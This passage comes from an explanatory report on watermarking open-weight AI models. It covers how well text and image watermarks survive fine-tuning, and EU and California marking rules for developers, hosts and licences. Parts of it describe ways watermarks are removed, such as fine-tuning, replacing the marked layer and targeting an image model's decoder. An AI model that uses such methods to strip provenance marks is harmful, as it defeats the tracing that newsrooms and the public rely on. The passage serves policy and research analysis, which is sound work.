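All these tests apply a fixed recipe and stop after a set number of steps. That is a reasonable way to study everyday use, since most people who compress or fine-tune a model are not thinking about its watermark. But someone determined to remove the watermark can keep going, try several methods and combine them with paraphrasing. A watermark that fails after 500 steps of ordinary training will not stop such a person, and surviving 2,500 steps does not prove that a watermark would withstand a longer or more varied attack.

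*OpenStamp* also tested a more drastic attack, which replaced the marked layer entirely and retrained it. After 800 million tokens of retraining, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 before the attack, so its text was useless. This shows that one crude method takes a lot of retraining, but it doesn't rule out better methods.

Keeping the detector secret helps the developer, because users who cannot run it don't know whether they have removed the watermark. But Knott and colleagues want the public to have access to detectors, and newsrooms need that access. A determined user could also use a public detector to check whether the watermark was gone.

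None of the durability experiments described here used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the leading open-weight models are many times larger. Scharff and colleagues consider their method conceptually straightforward to scale up, but watermarks might be more or less durable in larger models. The tests also concentrate on short passages of news-like prose, which is easier to watermark than code. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which they judged much less common among users of open models at the time.

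### Image models

In Klyman and DiResta's example, a trivial change removed Stable Diffusion's watermark, which was added by separate code. Developers can also build watermarks into the image model itself. Models like Stable Diffusion first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a component called the decoder turns into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the decoder to produce marked pictures, an approach that *Dynamic watermarks in images generated by diffusion models* (2025) describes as effective. *Image Watermarking of Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) trains the watermark into an earlier component, the diffusion model, which composes the picture. An extractor then reconstructs the watermark from a finished image, and a separate neural network uses the reconstruction to identify which model made the image.

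Durability is also an open problem for image watermarks. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) cites *Stable Signature is Unstable*, a paper on removing such watermarks whose title refers to the Fernandez method, Stable Signature. *Luminark* (2026) cites *SleeperMark*, a watermark designed to withstand fine-tuning.

The detection rates for text do not apply to images. People who fine-tune an image model to learn a new style often leave the decoder unchanged, so a watermark there may survive ordinary use better than a text watermark does. But because the decoder is a distinct part of the model, it is also an easier target for anyone trying to remove the mark.

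## What marking laws require of open models, and what developers do

Marking mandates took effect in both the EU and California on 2 August 2026, but they treat open weights differently. The EU mandate applies to whoever turns a model into a usable product and does not cover weights on their own. California's applies to large developers and, from January 2027, to platforms that offer weights for download.

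### The EU rule covers systems but not bare weights

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and give people who encounter it a way to check for the mark. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name. The definition covers those based outside the EU and those who offer their systems for free.

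The Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a chatbot or image generator released under an open-source licence has the same marking duty as a commercial one. The guidelines treat a model released by itself as only a component, so its developer has no duty under Article 50. The Commission encourages these developers to build in marking where proportionate and feasible. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

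On the Commission's reading, a laboratory that publishes the weights of an image model without any software for using them doesn't have to mark anything. A company that builds a public website on those weights is a provider and must mark the images, which it can do on its own server. A volunteer who packages the weights with a free, ready-to-use desktop program is probably a provider too, but users can alter that program on their own computers.

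A company that modifies someone else's system and offers the result under its own name becomes the provider of the new system, while the original provider remains responsible only for the original. The EU therefore does not make a developer answer for everyone else's copies, which was the duty Bommasani and colleagues feared most.

Users of these systems have separate duties. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The rule also applies to people outside the EU who direct deepfakes at EU audiences or post them on the open internet. It doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, such as the Commission's example of individuals sharing deepfakes on social media. Defamation, privacy and other laws still apply.

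WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, objects in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) that when private individuals use open weights informally, nobody has a duty to mark or label the result. This gap includes people motivated to spread disinformation. Some of them probably count as professional users and so have a duty to label their deepfakes, but they are unlikely to comply, and the content may carry no mark showing that it was AI-generated.

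The marking duty has two starting dates. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments published on 24 July, gave providers of older systems until 2 December, as the Commission explains. Content generated before 2 August doesn't need a mark.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. National authorities enforce the rule for most systems, but the EU's AI Office enforces it when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

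### What "technically feasible" asks of an open developer

A provider's marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable with other providers' methods. The Commission's definition of robustness covers deliberate attacks as well as ordinary changes such as cropping. Without any qualification, this requirement would be nearly impossible to meet for a system that people run on their own computers.

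However, Article 50(2) applies these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible". The Commission takes this to mean what a provider can do with current technology, given the system's architecture and operating environment. Providers don't have to use methods that are still under development or not yet on the market, and they can take cost into account. Experimental research does not necessarily count as the state of the art.

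The developer of a downloadable text generator could therefore argue that no available watermark embedded in the weights is durable enough, and the fine-tuning experiments would support this. The developer would find it harder to justify releasing the system with no mark at all, since it could include a sampling-time watermark and switch it on by default.

Feasibility is an objective test, so a volunteer project cannot excuse itself by saying it lacks the staff or money of a large company. Providers must also adapt their marking as the technology improves, which an open developer can do only in its next release.

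The Commission excludes source code from the marking duty, along with very short outputs such as single words and image captions. Developers of coding assistants therefore don't have to mark code, the kind of output in which text watermarks work worst.

The EU's Regulation 2026/1744 also addresses a harm that marking does little to prevent. It bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. If users get around the precautions, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributes the system, and the regulation lists open-source release as a relevant circumstance. Providers that keep control of a system by offering it through a website might have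 to do more, such as following up on reports of misuse.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act doesn't specify which marks to use. That detail is in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drafted as independent experts. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives a company a straightforward way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, and the Commission suggests they compare their measures with the code's.

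The drafters initially went further on open weights than the Act does. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft, from December 2025, suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in the weights during training. This was meant to help companies that build on a model meet their own duties, because they would start with a working watermark instead of having to design one.

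This measure was in doubt by spring 2026, when WITNESS urged the drafters not to remove it. WITNESS accepted that there were real concerns about feasibility and proposed dividing the work among three groups:

- Developers of base models would add the mark during training.
- People who fine-tune a model would preserve its mark where technically feasible.
- Hosting platforms would make sure that the models they distribute keep their marks, or add suitable ones.

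The first task is the most realistic, since developers can already train a watermark into a text model. The second is harder. Scharff and colleagues found that fine-tuning on German or maths could make the watermark undetectable in most of a model's text, and someone who fine-tunes a model may not have the detector needed to notice. A hosting platform would have the same difficulty with every model it carries, and it would have to alter other people's weights to "add" a missing mark.

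The final code appeared in June 2026. According to the law firm PLMJ's *Informative Note*, it recommends that the model incorporate watermarking. The Commission's guidelines, published the following month, likewise encourage developers of bare models to include marking but do not require it. A company that builds a product on open weights may rely on the model developer's mark, but it remains responsible for showing that the mark is good enough.

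The code also requires signatories to include terms that forbid users to strip metadata from AI-generated content, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Such terms are awkward for open-source developers, whose licences normally let people change the software however they like. In the marked-up copy of the second draft that WITNESS submitted, open-source developers need only mention the prohibition in the documentation. Users who are willing to comply can learn of the rule there, but developers have little power to stop others from removing the metadata.

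### California's duties on large developers and hosts

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. In its current form (SB 942, as amended by AB 853 in 2025), it applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a software practitioner's blog post from August 2026, estimates that perhaps a dozen companies meet this definition. It is unclear how anyone would count the monthly users of a model that people run on their own machines.

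These companies must offer a free public detection tool and let users add a visible label. They must also embed a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

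From 1 January 2027, the law also bars hosting platforms from knowingly making available a generative system that does not place the required disclosures. It defines a hosting platform as a website or app of any size that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights. Hugging Face and GitHub clearly qualify, and a university's download page could too. AB 3211, a California bill that failed in 2024, would also have restricted platforms from hosting generators that did not watermark their output.

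A host is easier to regulate than thousands of anonymous developers, and one decision by a large platform affects many downloads. But the platform would have to find out which models comply. The word "knowingly" protects a host that doesn't know a model lacks the disclosure, which may give platforms a reason not to test. The Build predicts that platforms' lawyers will prefer blunt measures, such as using filters, blocking Californian users, or requiring uploaders to declare that their models comply. The rule would not reach peer-to-peer file sharing.

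As The Build reads the law, the host's duty currently matters only for models from the few companies above the user threshold. Senator Becker's bill, SB 1000, would remove that threshold and drop the visible label, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1000 Third Reading* (2026). Someone who published a modified version of Stable Diffusion would then have the same basic duties as Google, and hosts could not knowingly offer any noncompliant model.

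When The Build described SB 1000 in August 2026, the bill was awaiting a final vote in the Assembly. It needed two-thirds majorities in both houses by the end of that month and then the Governor's signature, and it would take effect as soon as it was signed. The hosting duty that begins in January 2027 is already law and doesn't depend on the bill.

The bill would let developers direct users to someone else's detection tool, provided it worked with the developers' own disclosures, instead of having to run one themselves. That would help small developers, for whom a permanent public detection service could cost more than the model did.

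The Build finds SB 1000 ambiguous on feasibility. The bill would apply the marking duty "to the extent it is technically feasible", but would also delete a similar qualification from the requirement that the disclosure be extraordinarily hard to remove. Open developers cannot meet that requirement, so either the general qualification excuses them or they cannot lawfully publish in California. The second reading would produce the ban that members of the Stanford team predicted in 2023.

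### The conflict with open-source licences

California also tries to reach people who adapt a model through rules on its licence. According to a California Assembly analysis, the current rules say that a covered company that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If it learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence, and the licensee must stop using the system. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation* (2026) gives the deadline for revocation as 96 hours.

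The version of SB 1000 before the Assembly in August would shorten this to 72 hours and apply the rule to developers of any size. GitHub and other companies objected that open-source licences don't work this way. Under common licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, the developer gives everyone permission to use, change and share the work, and cannot withdraw that permission because somebody has broken a Californian marking rule.

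Suppose a developer publishes an image model under Apache 2.0, and a user removes the watermark and shares the modified version with a second user. The developer has no right to cancel the first user's licence for removing the watermark. Even if it could, the second user has permission under the same licence and may never have dealt with the developer. SB 1000 would still require a licensee whose authorisation has ended to stop making the system available, including copies and modified versions.

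The Assembly narrowed the rule on 9 June. It now concerns only an "identifiable" licensee, and the developer has no duty to monitor or investigate what licensees do. The Build concludes that a developer who publishes weights for anonymous download would have almost nothing to do under it. Bradley Kuhn, a free-software advocate, also thinks GitHub misunderstands how the rule would work, and adds that the AI systems are not truly free software.

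These answers reduce the practical burden but don't resolve the legal conflict. If someone who has adapted the model tells the developer that they removed the watermark, the developer knows who did it and would have to end a permission that its licence doesn't allow it to end. Open weights don't have to come with an open-source licence, so a company could avoid this by writing its own licence with a termination clause, but developers who want to use a standard open-source licence can't do that.

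The narrowing also limits what the rule can achieve, because the rule reaches a business that has a contract with the developer and is open about its changes, but not an anonymous user who downloads the model and removes the mark in private.

The two jurisdictions divide the duties as follows:

| Who | EU AI Act | California, from January 2027 | California under SB 1000, as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
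| Developer of bare weights | Encouraged to mark | Must mark if above a million monthly users | Must mark if publicly accessible |
| Company offering a public image generator built on open weights | Must mark | Must mark if above a million monthly users | Must mark |
| Platform hosting other people's weights | No marking duty | Must not knowingly host non-compliant systems | Same duty, covering many more models |
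| Anonymous person running a model at home for personal use | No marking or labelling duty | No direct marking duty | No direct marking duty |

### What developers have committed to

Many companies behind well-known open-weight models have signed the EU's code. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section on marking and detection. They include Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, as well as companies best known for hosted models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Model developers can sign this section even though the legal duty covers only systems.

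DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, are not on the list. Neither is Hugging Face or Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. These companies may comply with the Act in other ways, and some of what they publish may fall outside it. But a newsroom cannot assume that images from the most popular open models will carry a mark that follows the code. The list also doesn't show whether the signatories have put marks into the weights they publish.

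Compliance is much easier for a hosted model, as Anthropic's approach to Claude shows. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with sampling software on its own servers. When certain customer settings make the mark unreliable on older models, the company can identify the affected models and change the software or restrict the settings. Mistral can do the same for its hosted chatbot, but not for the copies of its models that other people run, including copies of the model it released over BitTorrent.
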